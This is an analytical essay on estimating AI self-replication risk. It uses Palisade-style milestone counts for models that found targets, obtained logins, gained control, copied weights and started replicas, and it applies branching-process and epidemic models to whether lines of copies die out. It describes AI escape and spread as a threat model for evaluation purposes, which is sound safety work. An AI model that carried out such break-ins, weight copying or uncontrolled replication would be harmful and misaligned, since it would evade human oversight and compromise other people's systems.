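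p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) recounts one of the original results, in which Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unaided runs at every step of a four-step task. Each step's success rate is the chance of completing it once all the earlier steps are done. Phuong's team calculated an upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance of completing the whole task. If the models had instead failed ten attempts at the whole task, a success rate as high as 26% would still have been possible.

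Multiplying the steps' success rates does not improve the estimate, however, if the rates all come from the same complete runs. Palisade's counts for Qwen3.5-122B on its first target show why. The table's nine steps are the eight milestones and the handoff, in which the agent starts a second agent to do the installation.

| Step | Succeeded / attempted | Rate | Added variance of log p |
|---|---|---|---|
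| Found the application | 45/47 | 96% | 0.001 |
| Obtained login details | 34/45 | 76% | 0.007 |
| Logged in | 31/34 | 91% | 0.003 |
| Gained full control | 30/31 | 97% | 0.001 |
| Started the second agent | 15/30 | 50% | 0.033 |
| Found the model files | 12/15 | 80% | 0.017 |
| Copied the weights | 9/12 | 75% | 0.028 |
| Started the model | 9/9 | 100% | 0 |
| Replica responded | 9/9 | 100% | 0 |

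Only the runs that complete one step attempt the next, so each numerator becomes the following denominator. When the nine rates are multiplied, everything cancels except 9/47. The uncertainty cancels in the same way. By the delta method, a step with k successes in n attempts adds 1/k − 1/n to the variance of log p, and the total is

(1/45 − 1/47) + (1/34 − 1/45) + … + (1/9 − 1/12) = 1/9 − 1/47 ≈ 0.090

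This is exactly the variance for nine successes in 47 complete runs.

In the breakdown, the handoff, the search for the model files and the copying of the weights account for 87% of the uncertainty. Air and colleagues attribute most failures after the handoff to overfilled context windows (the limited amount of text a model can work with at once) or transfers that timed out, rather than to a lack of ability. A better harness might therefore raise p considerably.

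Step counts also show that some zeros provide little evidence about the later steps. GPT-5 copied the weights in 20 of its 47 runs but never started the model. The exact formula gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the success rate for starting the model. Multiplying by 20/47 gives 5.9%, only slightly below the 6.2% limit from complete runs. GPT-5.1 started the model only once in 85 runs, so its runs include only one trial of the final step.

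Separate tests can do better because a failure at one step no longer prevents a test of the next. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, prove that N tests of every step never give a higher variance than N complete runs. On the logarithmic scale, the two variances are approximately

separate steps: (1/N) × Σ(1/pᵢ − 1)

complete runs: (1/N) × (1/p − 1)

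With Palisade's rates, the sum for separate steps is 2.08 and the corresponding term for complete runs is 4.22. Testing every step 47 times would therefore halve the variance and reduce the relative error from a factor of 1.8 to 1.5. But it would take 423 step tests, and the 47 complete runs contained only 232. Spreading 232 tests evenly over the nine steps would give a factor of 1.75, almost no improvement on the 1.8 from complete runs.

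Testing each step separately becomes useful when success is much rarer. If each of four steps succeeds 10% of the time, a complete run succeeds once in 10,000 tries, and an evaluator might run thousands without seeing a success. With a hundred tests of each step, the evaluator could estimate the probability of a complete success to within a factor of about 3.2.

### Why milestone estimates come out too low

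The milestone method assumes that every successful run passes through every step in the prescribed order. Højmark and colleagues tested how much this assumption matters on ten short computer tasks, several adapted from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. They ran GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 a hundred times on each complete task and a hundred times on each step.

When success required the right answer at every step in the right order, the true success rate fell inside the method's 97.5% interval on nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the milestone estimate was too low on all ten, and the true rate lay outside the interval on seven. In a scavenger hunt through computer folders, the estimate was 39% and the true rate was 79%. On the hardest task, the estimate was 0.1% and the true rate was 3%. At 40 attempts per copy, that true rate would give an R of 1.2, but the estimate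 would give 0.04.

The estimates were too low because the agents reached the answer by routes that the milestones left out. Some of Palisade's runs took similar shortcuts. On the second target, 107 runs gained full control, but only 90 had completed the preceding login step. An evaluator who tested full control only from a logged-in state would have missed the route that skips login.

Starting a step from a prepared state can bias the estimated success rate in either direction. On the hardest of the ten tasks, only seven of a hundred runs passed the first step, all with poor solutions, and starting the second step from those solutions lowered the estimate. Starting it from a human-written solution raised the estimate to 4.3%, compared with a true rate of 1% under the strict grading.

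Phuong's team used a method called *expert best-of-N* for steps that an agent never completed. The model proposes several next actions, and an expert goes through them from most to least probable and picks the first that would make progress. If that action is in position i, the method multiplies the estimated success probability by 1/(i(i + 1)). This factor is one half even when the model's first choice is right, so ten trivially easy actions reduce the estimate to about 1 in 1,000.

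Højmark and colleagues found that expert best-of-N underestimated the true success rate on every task, and that its estimates had little relation to the true rates. On a simple doubling exercise that the agent completed 96% of the time, the estimate was 0.4%. Because the method underestimates success rates, it is a poor basis for ruling out growth.

One recommendation is to borrow from rare-event sampling, which physicists and engineers use for events too rare to observe directly. One such method, *multilevel splitting*, repeatedly copies the simulations that have come closest to the event and continues from there. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts it to language models by working with their internal activations. Its method returned fewer estimates of zero than the alternatives and often gave more accurate ones. The paper also proposes a scoring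 rule that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates, which suits a forecast where missing possible growth is the worse mistake. These experiments concern rare model behaviours, though. A replication run also changes the machines around it, so an evaluator would have to copy those machines' states too.

### From one attempt to a long campaign

A spreading agent would try many times, so an upper limit on its chance of success in a single attempt is not enough. Gemini failed all ten attempts at each of four steps. From this record, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many step attempts an agent could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%. That number depends on whether a failure erases the agent's progress.

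The calculation treats a set of success rates for the four steps as compatible with the record if those rates would give forty failures at least a 2.5% chance. The product of the four compatible rates is largest when they are all equal. Solving (1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.025 gives a rate of 8.8% per step, so the highest compatible chance of passing all four in a row is 0.00006, or about 1 in 16,600.

If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it must pass all four steps in a row. In B attempts, such a streak could end at any of B − 3 points, so the agent's chance of finishing is at most (B − 3) × 0.00006. This bound stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, and a more exact, computer-assisted calculation extends the guarantee to 185.

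If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total. At 8.8% per attempt, its chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in ten attempts and just over 1% in eleven. To keep the risk below 1%, the same forty failures therefore support a limit of only ten attempts, compared with 169 to 185 if the agent loses its progress. With twenty failed tests per step instead of ten, the limits rise to 19 attempts with progress kept and 2,427 with progress lost.

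A 1% chance of finishing is a much stricter standard than the growth threshold. If a copy started over after each success, it would average less than one new copy until it had made about 16,600 step attempts if failures erase progress, or only about 45 if they don't. Both figures are illustrative and are calculated from the same limit of 8.8% per step.

Replication probably lies between the two cases. A copy that moves to a new host has to break in again, and in R = c × p every attempt is likewise a fresh start. But an agent that already controls a host can retry a failed installation, the step where most of Palisade's runs failed after gaining control. An installation script that worked once could also help on the next host.

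All these guarantees rest on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the *transport assumption*, which is that the success rates measured from prepared states are at least as high as those the agent would have in deployment, whatever has happened up to that point. The step tests do not check this assumption. It fails if the agent learns from earlier attempts or reaches a state more favourable than the one the evaluators prepared. Their model also assumes there are no alternative routes, but Højmark's experiments and Palisade's second target show that such routes are a real possibility.

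Multiplying the success rates of individual steps can give too low a rate for the whole task, even when each step's rate is correct, if the steps share a cause of success. Suppose one host in ten has compatible software and enough memory, and that all four steps always succeed on such hosts and always fail on the others. If each step were tested separately on randomly chosen hosts, it would succeed 10% of the time, and multiplying the four rates would give 1 in 10,000. But an agent that passes the first step must be on a suitable host, so it will pass the other three, and the true rate for the whole task is 10%. At twenty attempts per copy, R is 2, while the multiplied estimate gives 0.002.

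If step outcomes can depend on one another in any way, testing the steps separately loses its advantage. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite an older result from software reliability under which the forty step failures would then support an upper limit of about 9% on the success rate for the whole task, roughly what forty failed complete runs would give. The far lower limit of 1 in 16,600 comes almost entirely from assuming that no shared cause affects the steps. An evaluator can test that assumption on an easier version of the task, where complete runs succeed often enough to compare their success rate with the product of the step rates.

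## When a line of copies dies out and when it keeps growing

Even if evaluators knew p and c exactly, chance would still affect what happens to a particular line of copies. A *branching process* is the standard model for calculating how likely a line is to die out.

### From surnames to copies

In *On the Probability of the Extinction of Families* (1874), Watson and Galton worked out how fast surnames disappear by chance. In their model, each man independently has zero, one, two or more sons who reach adulthood, with the same probabilities in every generation, and a surname is lost when a generation of its bearers has no such sons. They also treated generations as separate, although they knew that real ones overlap. The model, now called the Galton–Watson process, applies equally well to copies, with a line of copies in place of a surname.

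If a copy makes five attempts that each succeed independently with probability p, the number of new copies follows a binomial distribution:

P(k new copies) = C(5, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁻ᵏ

Here C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose which k attempts succeed. With p = 0.25, R is 1.25, and a copy starts no new copies 23.7% of the time, one 39.6% of the time, two 26.4% of the time, and three or more 10.4% of the time. Watson and Galton used these same probabilities as an example, guessing that the real distribution of sons per man might look similar.

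Starting from one copy, the average size of generation g is R^g, or 9.3 in the tenth generation at R = 1.25, but few lines are close to that average. Write σ² for the variance of the number of new copies per copy, which is c × p × (1 − p), or 0.94 in this case. The variance of the size of generation g, as given in *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* (2020), is

σ² × R^g × (R^g − 1) / (R² − R)

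For the tenth generation, this gives a standard deviation of 15, which is larger than the average. More than half of the lines have died out by then, and the rest average about 20 copies each.

### The extinction equation

Let q_g be the probability that a line has died out by generation g. For the line to be gone one generation later, every new copy that the first copy started must have a line that dies out within g generations. If there are k new copies, that happens with probability q_g multiplied by itself k times. Averaging over k gives

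q_(g+1) = f(q_g), where f(s) = Σ P(k) × sᵏ

The function f is the *generating function* of the number of new copies. For c independent attempts it simplifies to

f(s) = (1 − p + p × s)^c

A copy's line dies out only if each of its c attempts either fails, with probability 1 − p, or produces a copy whose own line dies out, with probability p × s.

The calculation starts from q₀ = 0 and substitutes repeatedly. For p = 0.25, Watson and Galton found that 23.7% of lines are gone after one generation, 34.6% after two, 41.0% after three and 53.3% after ten. The figure levels off at 55.3%, where another substitution no longer changes it. The probability of eventual extinction, q, therefore satisfies

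q = f(q)

The value q = 1 always solves this equation, because f(1) = 1. But the sequence starts at zero and climbs, so it stops at the smallest solution. Watson and Galton overlooked the smaller solution and concluded that every surname must eventually disappear, even in a growing population. They reasoned that a lost surname never comes back and that every generation brings a further chance of loss. But in a growing population, surviving families tend to get larger, and the further chance of loss shrinks so quickly that the total chance of loss stays below 100%.

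The table gives the results for five attempts per copy. A line that never dies out grows without limit in this model, so the last column is the chance of lasting growth.

| p | R | Chance of extinction | Chance of lasting growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.75 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.21 | 1.05 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.325 | 1.625 | 24% | 76% |

A line with R above 1 can still die out because it starts small. At p = 0.25, the first copy fails in all five attempts 24% of the time, and these immediate failures make up 43% of all extinctions. About 96% of extinctions happen within ten generations. Once a line has ten running copies, it dies out only if the lines descending from all ten fail, which is very unlikely.

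The threshold at R = 1 follows from the shape of f. Its graph bends upwards and has slope R at (1, 1). If R is 1 or less, the graph stays above the diagonal line q = s until that point, so the only solution is q = 1. If R is greater than 1, the graph is below the diagonal just before that point, so it must have crossed the diagonal earlier.

When R is exactly 1, the size of a line keeps fluctuating, and a line that reaches zero can't recover. Watson and Galton considered a case where each man has zero, one or two sons with equal probability. A third of the surnames are gone after one generation and 68% after five, while the total population stays constant. With five attempts per copy and p = 0.2, 19% of lines still exist after ten generations and 2.4% after a hundred. The lines that survive a hundred generations average 42 copies each, which keeps the average over all lines at one. Kolmogorov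 (1938), in *Solution of A Biological Problem*, showed that the surviving share eventually falls as 2/(σ² × g). The only exception is a line in which every copy always produces exactly one successor, which *Component structure of the configuration model* (2016) excludes from its theorem.

### Computer worms and the cost of certain extinction

A computer worm is a program that spreads from machine to machine without human help. Worms that find targets by contacting random internet addresses fit the same model, with each address contacted counting as an attempt. Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi (2005), in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, proved that such a worm is certain to die out if and only if each infected machine contacts at most 1/p addresses before someone removes it, which is the same threshold as p = 1/c. For the Code Red worm of 2001, which infected more than 359,000 machines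 in under 14 hours, the limit would have been 11,930 addresses per machine.

This condition doesn't depend on speed, because a fast worm and a slow one have the same R if each infected machine contacts the same number of addresses before its removal. Sellke and colleagues therefore proposed capping the number of different addresses that each machine can contact over several weeks. In a 30-day record of 1,645 machines at a research laboratory, the busiest contacted about 4,000 addresses, so a cap of 5,000 would have affected none of them. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) use the same multiplication for AI agents that influence one another. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, they multiply the number of sessions a misbehaving agent passes its work to by the chance that each one adopts the behaviour.

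A line that is certain to die out can still do a lot of damage first. When R is below 1, the average total number of copies, including the first, is

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

At R = 0.75, the average total is four. In the running example, where R is 0.957, it is 23.5, with a standard deviation of about 100. Most lines are therefore tiny, and a few are very large. At R = 1, extinction is still certain, but the average total is infinite.

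Sellke and colleagues simulated Code Red a thousand times, starting with ten infected machines and letting each infected machine scan at most 10,000 addresses, which gives an R of about 0.83. In 95% of the simulations the worm infected fewer than 150 machines before it died out. Two outbreaks that they plot reached about 300 and 55 machines with the same settings.

### Survival just above the threshold

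When R is only slightly above 1, a simple formula gives the chance of lasting growth. Let π = 1 − q be that chance. Since π is small, the generating function near s = 1 is approximately

f(1 − π) ≈ 1 − R × π + ½ × f″(1) × π²

The second derivative f″(1) is the average of k(k − 1), which equals σ² + R² − R. When R is close to 1, this is nearly σ². The extinction equation requires f(1 − π) to equal 1 − π, so

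(R − 1) × π ≈ ½ × σ² × π²

and dividing by π gives

π ≈ 2(R − 1)/σ²

*Haldane's asymptotics for supercritical branching processes in an iid random environment* (Boenkost and Kersting, 2021) credits the formula to the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, who wanted to know how often a beneficial mutation survives when it first appears in one individual. If carriers leave an average of 1.01 offspring with a variance of about one, the mutation has a 2% chance of surviving.

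With five attempts per copy, σ² is 0.8 at the threshold, so each increase of 0.01 in R adds about 2.5 percentage points to the chance of lasting growth. The formula is accurate only close to the threshold. At R = 1.05 it gives 12.1%, when the exact chance is 11.6%. At R = 1.25 it gives 53%, when the exact chance is 45%, and at R = 1.625 it gives 114%, which is impossible.

### Uneven reproduction

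Because σ² is in the denominator, a line is less likely to survive if a few copies produce most of the successors, even when the average stays the same. The table compares four ways of reaching R = 1.25. In the third row, each copy has a 20% chance of removal after every attempt, so it makes five attempts on average but may make only one. In the last row, a quarter of the copies land on networks where all five attempts succeed, and the rest land on networks where none do.

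| How copies reproduce | σ² | Lasting growth from one copy | Chance that ten founding copies all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 independent attempts, p = 25% | 0.94 | 45% | 0.3% |
| 240 independent attempts, p = 0.52% | 1.24 | 37% | 0.9% |
| Random removal, average of 5 attempts, p = 25% | 2.19 | 25% | 5.6% |
| All 5 attempts succeed or all fail | 4.69 | 11% | 31% |

At the opposite extreme, suppose three copies in four produce exactly one successor and the fourth produces two. R is again 1.25, but the line can never die out because every copy produces at least one successor.

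In all of these cases, one copy's luck is independent of another's. Boenkost and Kersting study what happens when conditions change for the whole population from one generation to the next, as they might if a security update reached every host at once. Let R̄ be the average of R over generations and ν its variance between them. Near the threshold, the chance of lasting growth becomes

π ≈ (2(R̄ − 1) − ν)/σ²

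If ν is more than 2(R̄ − 1), extinction is certain even though the average R is above 1. For example, suppose a coin toss decides whether R is 2 or 0.5 in each generation. The average is 1.25, but a good generation followed by a bad one multiplies the population by 2 × 0.5 = 1. The typical line therefore doesn't grow over many generations, and it eventually dies out. The average size still grows as 1.25^g, because a few lucky lines become enormous.

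A model that gives every copy five independent attempts will overstate the chance of lasting growth if copies differ in their opportunities. Measuring how unevenly real copies reproduce is a separate matter.

### Starting with many copies

If N founding copies reproduce independently, all of their lines die out with probability q^N, so the chance of lasting growth is

1 − q^N

*EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses this result to model malicious code that AI coding agents copy into their own tool libraries. At R = 1.25, a single founder has about a 55% chance of failing, and the chance that ten founders all fail is 0.553¹⁰, or about 0.3%.

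With more founders, the chance of lasting growth rises more steeply as R increases above 1, but the threshold stays at 1. At R = 1, the chance is zero for any number of founders. At R = 1.05, it is 12% from one copy, 71% from ten and more than 99.99% from a hundred. With a hundred founders, a very small increase in R from 1 therefore changes the forecast from certain extinction to near-certain growth.

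The near-threshold formula also shows how many founders it takes. When π is small, the chance that all N fail is about e^(−N × π), which is 5% when N × π = 3. A 95% chance of lasting growth therefore requires about

N = 3σ²/(2(R − 1))

founders. With five attempts per copy, that is about 25 at R = 1.05 and 120 at R = 1.01.

These figures assume that the founders don't share a weakness. Ten copies made from the same faulty installation could all fail together. In the coin-toss example, the lines from even a thousand founders would eventually die out, because bad generations affect all of them.

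Founders could also help one another. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, consider agents that pool their efforts, so that their success probability rises with population size. A large group can then grow even if a small one would shrink. In one hypothetical example, growth requires a success probability of 20%. A group of 16 agents achieves only 10%, and a group needs more than about 463 agents to grow.

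### Growth without removal

The threshold exists because copies stop after a limited number of attempts. Crawley and Tanaka's equation for agents that work independently makes the role of removal explicit. If N is the number of copies and τ the time that one attempt takes, then

τ × dN/dt = N × (κ × p − μ)

where κ is the average number of copies that a successful attempt adds and μ is the fraction of copies lost during each attempt. Growth requires p to exceed μ/κ. With κ = 1 and a fifth of the copies lost per attempt, a copy makes five attempts on average, and the threshold is 0.2, as before.

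If μ is zero, the threshold is also zero, and any p above zero produces growth. Suppose each attempt takes an hour and p is 9/47. With a fifth of the copies removed every hour, the expected population halves about every 81 hours. Without removal, it doubles every 3.6 hours. Even a success rate of one in a thousand would double it in 29 days. Early models of computer worms behaved the same way. One that Sellke and colleagues discuss is

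dI/dt = β × I × (V − I)

where I is the number of infected machines, V the number of vulnerable ones and β the infection rate. For any β above zero, the worm spreads until it has infected all V machines.

A model without removal can't predict extinction, whatever the data. Every existing copy carries on, so the population never falls. In the branching process, the first copy would always be present in the next generation, which multiplies the generating function by s:

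f(s) = s × (1 − p + p × s)^c

The smallest solution of q = f(q) is then zero.

Adding removal to an equation for average numbers restores the threshold but still leaves out chance. Starting from one copy at R = 1.25, Crawley and Tanaka's equation gives smooth growth, while the branching process gives a 55% chance of extinction when each copy makes five attempts and 75% when removal is random. Below the threshold, their equation gives an ever smaller fraction of a copy that never reaches zero. The difference hardly matters for large populations, but a forecast that starts from a single copy needs to include both removal and chance.

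## How small errors become large near the threshold

The growth model takes a single value of p, but nine successes in 47 runs are consistent with a range of values. Multiplying the Wilson interval, 10.4% to 32.5%, by five attempts per copy gives an R between 0.52 and 1.63. If R is 0.52, every line of copies dies out, most within a few generations, but if R is 1.63, a single copy has a 76% chance of starting a line that never dies out.

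With a flat prior, the posterior distribution of p is Beta(10, 39), which gives a 50.0% probability that p exceeds 0.2 and hence that R exceeds 1. With the Jeffreys prior, the probability is 46%. The data therefore give almost no indication of whether copies would die out or could keep growing.

The posterior probability is still a better summary than the verdict from the observed rate. Eight successes would have given a 36% probability that R exceeds 1, and ten would have given 64%. One success more or fewer than nine moves the probability by 14 percentage points, while going from nine to ten changes the verdict from certain extinction to possible growth. With 47 runs and five attempts per copy, any result from 5 to 14 successes leaves the threshold inside the Wilson interval.

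### What changes at the threshold

The average total number of copies in a line, 1/(1 − R), is 10 at R = 0.9, 100 at R = 0.99 and infinite at R = 1. An error of 0.01 in R can therefore change the forecast from 100 copies to infinitely many.

As R rises above 1, the chance of lasting growth increases gradually with one founding copy but very steeply with a hundred. The effect of a small error in R therefore also depends on how many copies the forecast starts with.

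Early spread may not show which side of the threshold a population is on. *A new threshold reveals the uncertainty about the effect of school opening* (2021) simulated Covid-19 outbreaks with two transmission rates in schools, one below a threshold and one above it. After a slight change to the initial number of cases and some added noise, the two curves were almost indistinguishable. Initial case numbers are poorly known, so two studies of the same outbreak could place it on opposite sides of the threshold.

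### Errors multiply with each generation

Taking the logarithm of the average size of generation g, N × R^g, turns the power into a product:

log(size) = log N + g × log R

The error in the logarithm of the size after g generations is g times the error in log R. With c fixed, the error in log R equals the error in log p. Nine successes in 47 runs leave p uncertain by a factor of 1.8 either way, so the size after g generations is uncertain by a factor of 1.8^g either way.

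The table shows how quickly the forecasts diverge when starting from a single copy. The last three columns give the average size of each generation at the lower end of the interval for R, at the observed rate, and at the upper end.

| Generation | Error factor, either way | R = 0.52 | R = 0.96 | R = 1.63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.52 | 0.96 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 19 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 11 |
| 10 | 360 | 0.0015 | 0.65 | 130 |
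| 20 | 127,000 | 0.000002 | 0.42 | 17,000 |

Twenty generations would take at most about two to four days if each copy made five attempts in a row, at the 30 to 60 minutes per replication that Air and colleagues measured.

If the estimate of R is off by a factor of 1.8, the forecast for the twentieth generation is off by a factor of 127,000, whatever the value of R. Near the threshold, that is the difference between no copies and thousands. Forecasting the twentieth generation to within a factor of ten would require knowing R to within 12%. By the delta method, that would take about 1,200 runs at the observed success rate.

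### Why the average is 11,600 and the median is 1

A common way to condense an uncertain forecast into one number is to average it over the posterior. For this model the average has an exact formula. A Beta(α, β) distribution gives each value of p a weight proportional to

p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1)

Averaging R^g means multiplying this weight by c^g × p^g and adding up over all values of p. The factor p^g merely raises the first exponent, so the result has the shape of another Beta distribution, with α + g in place of α. The ratio of the two distributions' normalising constants simplifies to a product:

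average of R^g = c^g × Π (α + i)/(α + β + i), for i from 0 to g − 1

With α = 10, β = 39 and c = 5, the average number of copies is 2.2 in the fifth generation, 17 in the tenth and about 11,600 in the twentieth.

The median of R^g is much easier to find because R^g always increases with R, so we can take the median of R and raise it to the power g. The median of R is almost exactly 1, and so is the median of R^g in every generation.

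The gap arises because the terms of the product increase. Each term, multiplied by c, is the average R that an analyst would calculate after seeing i more successes and no more failures. This average is 1.02 in the first generation, 1.64 in the tenth and 2.13 in the twentieth. Each possible value of R stays fixed, but the average population grows faster each generation because the highest values of R account for a growing share of it.

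By the twentieth generation, the contribution of each success rate to the average population follows a Beta(30, 39) distribution. Half of the average comes from success rates above 43%, which have a posterior probability of about 1 in 3,400. About 97% comes from rates above the upper end of the 95% credible interval. Only 3% of the posterior implies a population at least as large as the average. The average of 11,600 is therefore a poor guide to what is likely to happen, because it depends almost entirely on the part of the distribution that the 47 runs constrain least.

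Approximating the upper tail badly can make the average much less accurate. If an analyst takes the standard error of 0.30 in log p and assumes a normal curve on the logarithmic scale, centred on the observed rate, the average for the twentieth generation is about 27 million. Half of that average comes from success rates above 115%, which are impossible. The same approximation is harmless for a rough interval around p, because the far tail hardly affects it.

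The average forecast can grow large even when the evidence strongly favours extinction. Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 2 of 36 runs. If an agent with that record made copies as capable as itself, and each made five attempts, the posterior probability of R exceeding 1 would be only 1.3%. The number of copies per generation, averaged over the posterior, would fall to 0.07 by the sixth generation, then rise to 18 by the twentieth.

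When the model uses a single value of R, its answer for a given generation depends heavily on which value is chosen. The observed rate gives 0.42 copies, and the posterior mean of R, 1.02, gives 1.5. Neither figure shows how wide the range is.

The median of R^g can also mislead, because R^g is already an average over chance. If R is exactly 1, the average number of copies stays at one, but 89% of lines have died out by the twentieth generation, so the median number of running copies is zero. A more informative summary gives the probability that R exceeds 1 and low, middle and high values of R^g for a few generations.

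The coin-toss example, in which R changed at random between generations, had a similar gap between the average and the typical line. *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty* (2023) describes the same effect in biology, and *Dynamical Optimization Theory of a Diversified Portfolio* describes it for investments with random returns.

An unknown but constant success rate p has a much stronger effect than one that varies between generations, because the error never cancels. If every generation drew a fresh p from the posterior, high and low values would partly offset each other, and after twenty generations the error would be a factor of about 14 instead of 127,000. The average would be 1.5 copies and the median about 0.7. Treating uncertainty about a constant rate as fresh variation in each generation therefore makes a forecast look far too precise.

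### Doubling times that pass through infinity

Forecasts of growth often give a doubling time, since it is easy to picture. Measured in generations, it is

doubling time = ln 2 / ln R

As R falls towards 1, ln R approaches zero and the doubling time goes to infinity. The doubling time is 1.4 generations at R = 1.63, 14 at R = 1.05 and 70 at R = 1.01. Below the threshold, where R is less than 1, the formula gives a negative number whose absolute value is the population's halving time.

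Crawley and Tanaka's equation shows the same instability when growth is expressed in hours. If each attempt takes one hour and a fifth of the copies are lost in that time, nine successes in 47 runs gives a population that halves every 81 hours. Ten would give one that doubles every 54 hours. The growth rates are close, at −0.9% and +1.3% per hour.

Across the Wilson interval, the growth rate runs from −9.6% to +12.5% per hour, a finite interval that includes zero. As the growth rate rises from −9.6% to zero, the halving time increases from 7.2 hours to infinity. As the growth rate then rises from zero to +12.5%, the doubling time falls from infinity to 5.5 hours. No pair of finite endpoints can describe this range. If an analyst discards the values of R below 1 and reports a doubling time for the rest, the upper limit will depend more on where the calculation was cut off than on the agent.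 The average doubling time over the remaining values is also infinite. The growth rate has none of these problems, so it is the better quantity to report near the threshold.

### Forecasts far from the threshold

The direction of the forecast becomes reliable once the whole interval for R lies on one side of the threshold. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs. Its copies ran a weaker model, but if an agent with the same success rate made copies as good as itself, and each copy made five attempts, the Wilson interval for R would run from 3.25 to 4.51. Even at the lower end, a single copy would have a 99.4% chance of starting a line that never dies out.

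The size of the population would remain uncertain, because an error in p of only a factor of 1.17 becomes a factor of 25 in either direction after twenty generations. The central forecast of 1.3 trillion copies also exceeds the number of computers that could host them, so the supply of hosts would limit the population long before the twentieth generation.

The time the population takes to reach a given size is safer to forecast. This hypothetical population would reach a thousand copies after 4.6 to 5.9 generations, while in the running example the range is from 14 generations to never. When R is well above 1, an error in R that compounds into a very wide range of sizes may therefore make only a small difference in timing.

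A forecast of extinction can be equally clear. Two successes in 36 runs, at five attempts per copy, give an interval for R from about 0.08 to 0.91. The whole interval is below 1, so the line is forecast to die out. At ten attempts per copy, the interval would include values above 1, and the forecast would no longer hold across it.

### The same problem in epidemics

Epidemiologists met this difficulty during the Covid-19 pandemic. In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) asked whether anyone could forecast the peak of an epidemic while it was still growing. They added home confinement to a standard model that divides people into susceptible, infected and removed. In this model, strict confinement pushes the reproduction number below 1 and ends the growth, while milder confinement only slows it. The curve of infections bends in both cases, so early bending does not show that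 the measures will end the growth.

A model with four parameters fitted to Spain's daily figures up to 29 March 2020 matched the past well, but its 95% forecast ranged from infections levelling off to infections still growing exponentially. The epidemic peaked because of the confinement in only 26% of the posterior. Regions closer to the threshold had wider forecasts.

Active cases in Spain peaked around 18 April, but the government had tightened the confinement on 30 March, so we can't use this outcome to judge whether 26% was a good forecast for the earlier measures. The rest of the epidemic was still hard to predict after the peak. With data up to 9 May, the estimated date when confirmed cases would fall below 1,000 had a range of about three months.

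The model used by Castro and colleagues contains no chance in the spread itself, so the opposing forecasts came from uncertain parameters. To test whether poor data were to blame, they generated perfect data from the model, using parameter values for which confinement would fail. A fit to the growth phase still gave confinement a 3% chance of success. More days of data did not always narrow the forecast, because different combinations of parameters could produce similar early curves. Replication tests have the advantage that evaluators observe successes and failures directly, and more runs across enough different targets would steadily narrow the range for p.

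A forecast can still be useful when the reproduction number, R, is near 1. *Sensitivity analysis of epidemic forecasting and spreading on networks* (Boudreau, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) lists estimates for several outbreaks. For influenza in Italy in 2009, R was 1.32, with an interval from 1.30 to 1.34, and the chance that one case would start a large epidemic was between 37% and 42%. For SARS in Singapore in 2003, R was higher, at 1.63, but its interval ran from 0.54 to 2.56, so the chance of a large epidemic could be anywhere from zero to 46%. The influenza forecast was more precise because R was known to within about 2%.

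Boudreau and colleagues also tested whether forecasts are most sensitive at R = 1, as is commonly believed. They made small random changes to the probabilities that a patient infects zero, one, two or more others, then re-solved the extinction equation. The chance of extinction was most sensitive near R = 1 only when patients infected fairly similar numbers of people. When a few patients caused most infections, it was most sensitive at higher values of R, where a small change could turn a low chance of an epidemic into a high one.

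The dispersion parameter, k, measures unevenness and is smaller when infections are more concentrated. The pattern changed at k = 0.3, which at R = 1 means a variance of 4.3 in the number of new infections per patient. In the running example, five independent attempts per copy give a variance of 0.8, so it belongs with the more even outbreaks, for which the threshold is the most sensitive point. If a few copies on well-connected networks produced most of the successors, an R of 2 or 3 might no longer be far enough from 1 to estimate the chance of extinction reliably.

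### Chance at the start of an outbreak

Better estimates of R would not reduce chance variation. According to *Prediction of invasion from the early stage of an epidemic* (2012), forecasts of an epidemic's course become less certain the further ahead they extend, until they are no longer useful. In the simplest model, this limit does not apply to predicting the probability that an epidemic takes hold, because that probability depends only on how easily the disease spreads.

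*Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* (Drake, 2005) calculates how much uncertainty in an outbreak's final size comes from chance alone, assuming that the rates of infection and removal are known exactly. For outbreaks that are certain to end, the standard deviation of the final size exceeds the average whenever R is above about 0.41. With five independent attempts per copy, this happens when R is above 0.53. In the running example, with R exactly 0.957, the standard deviation is more than four times the average.

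Drake also modelled outbreaks that start above the threshold before control measures reduce R to 0.5. Outbreaks that began with an R of about 1.1 were smaller on average than those that began at 2, but their sizes varied more relative to that average. Chance variation, like parameter uncertainty, therefore makes forecasts less reliable near the threshold.

Nicol (2006), in *The Impact of Stochastic Variance on Worm Propagation and Detection*, found very high chance variation in the infection times of computer worms and traced most of it to the gaps between the first few infections. Nicol warned against testing worm defences with models that leave this variation out. Rohloff and Başar (2005), in *Stochastic behavior of random constant scanning worms*, asked when such models are still good enough.

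Rohloff and Başar's journal version, *Deterministic and Stochastic Models for the Detection of Random Constant Scanning Worms*, includes five simulations of the Code Red worm, each starting from one infected machine. The growth curves look like a single curve shifted in time by up to several hours. Simulations that started with half of the vulnerable machines infected were practically identical. They conclude that a model without chance is adequate between the earliest and latest stages, if the exact starting time doesn't matter. This is compatible with Nicol's warning, since the important variation occurs at the beginning in both studies.

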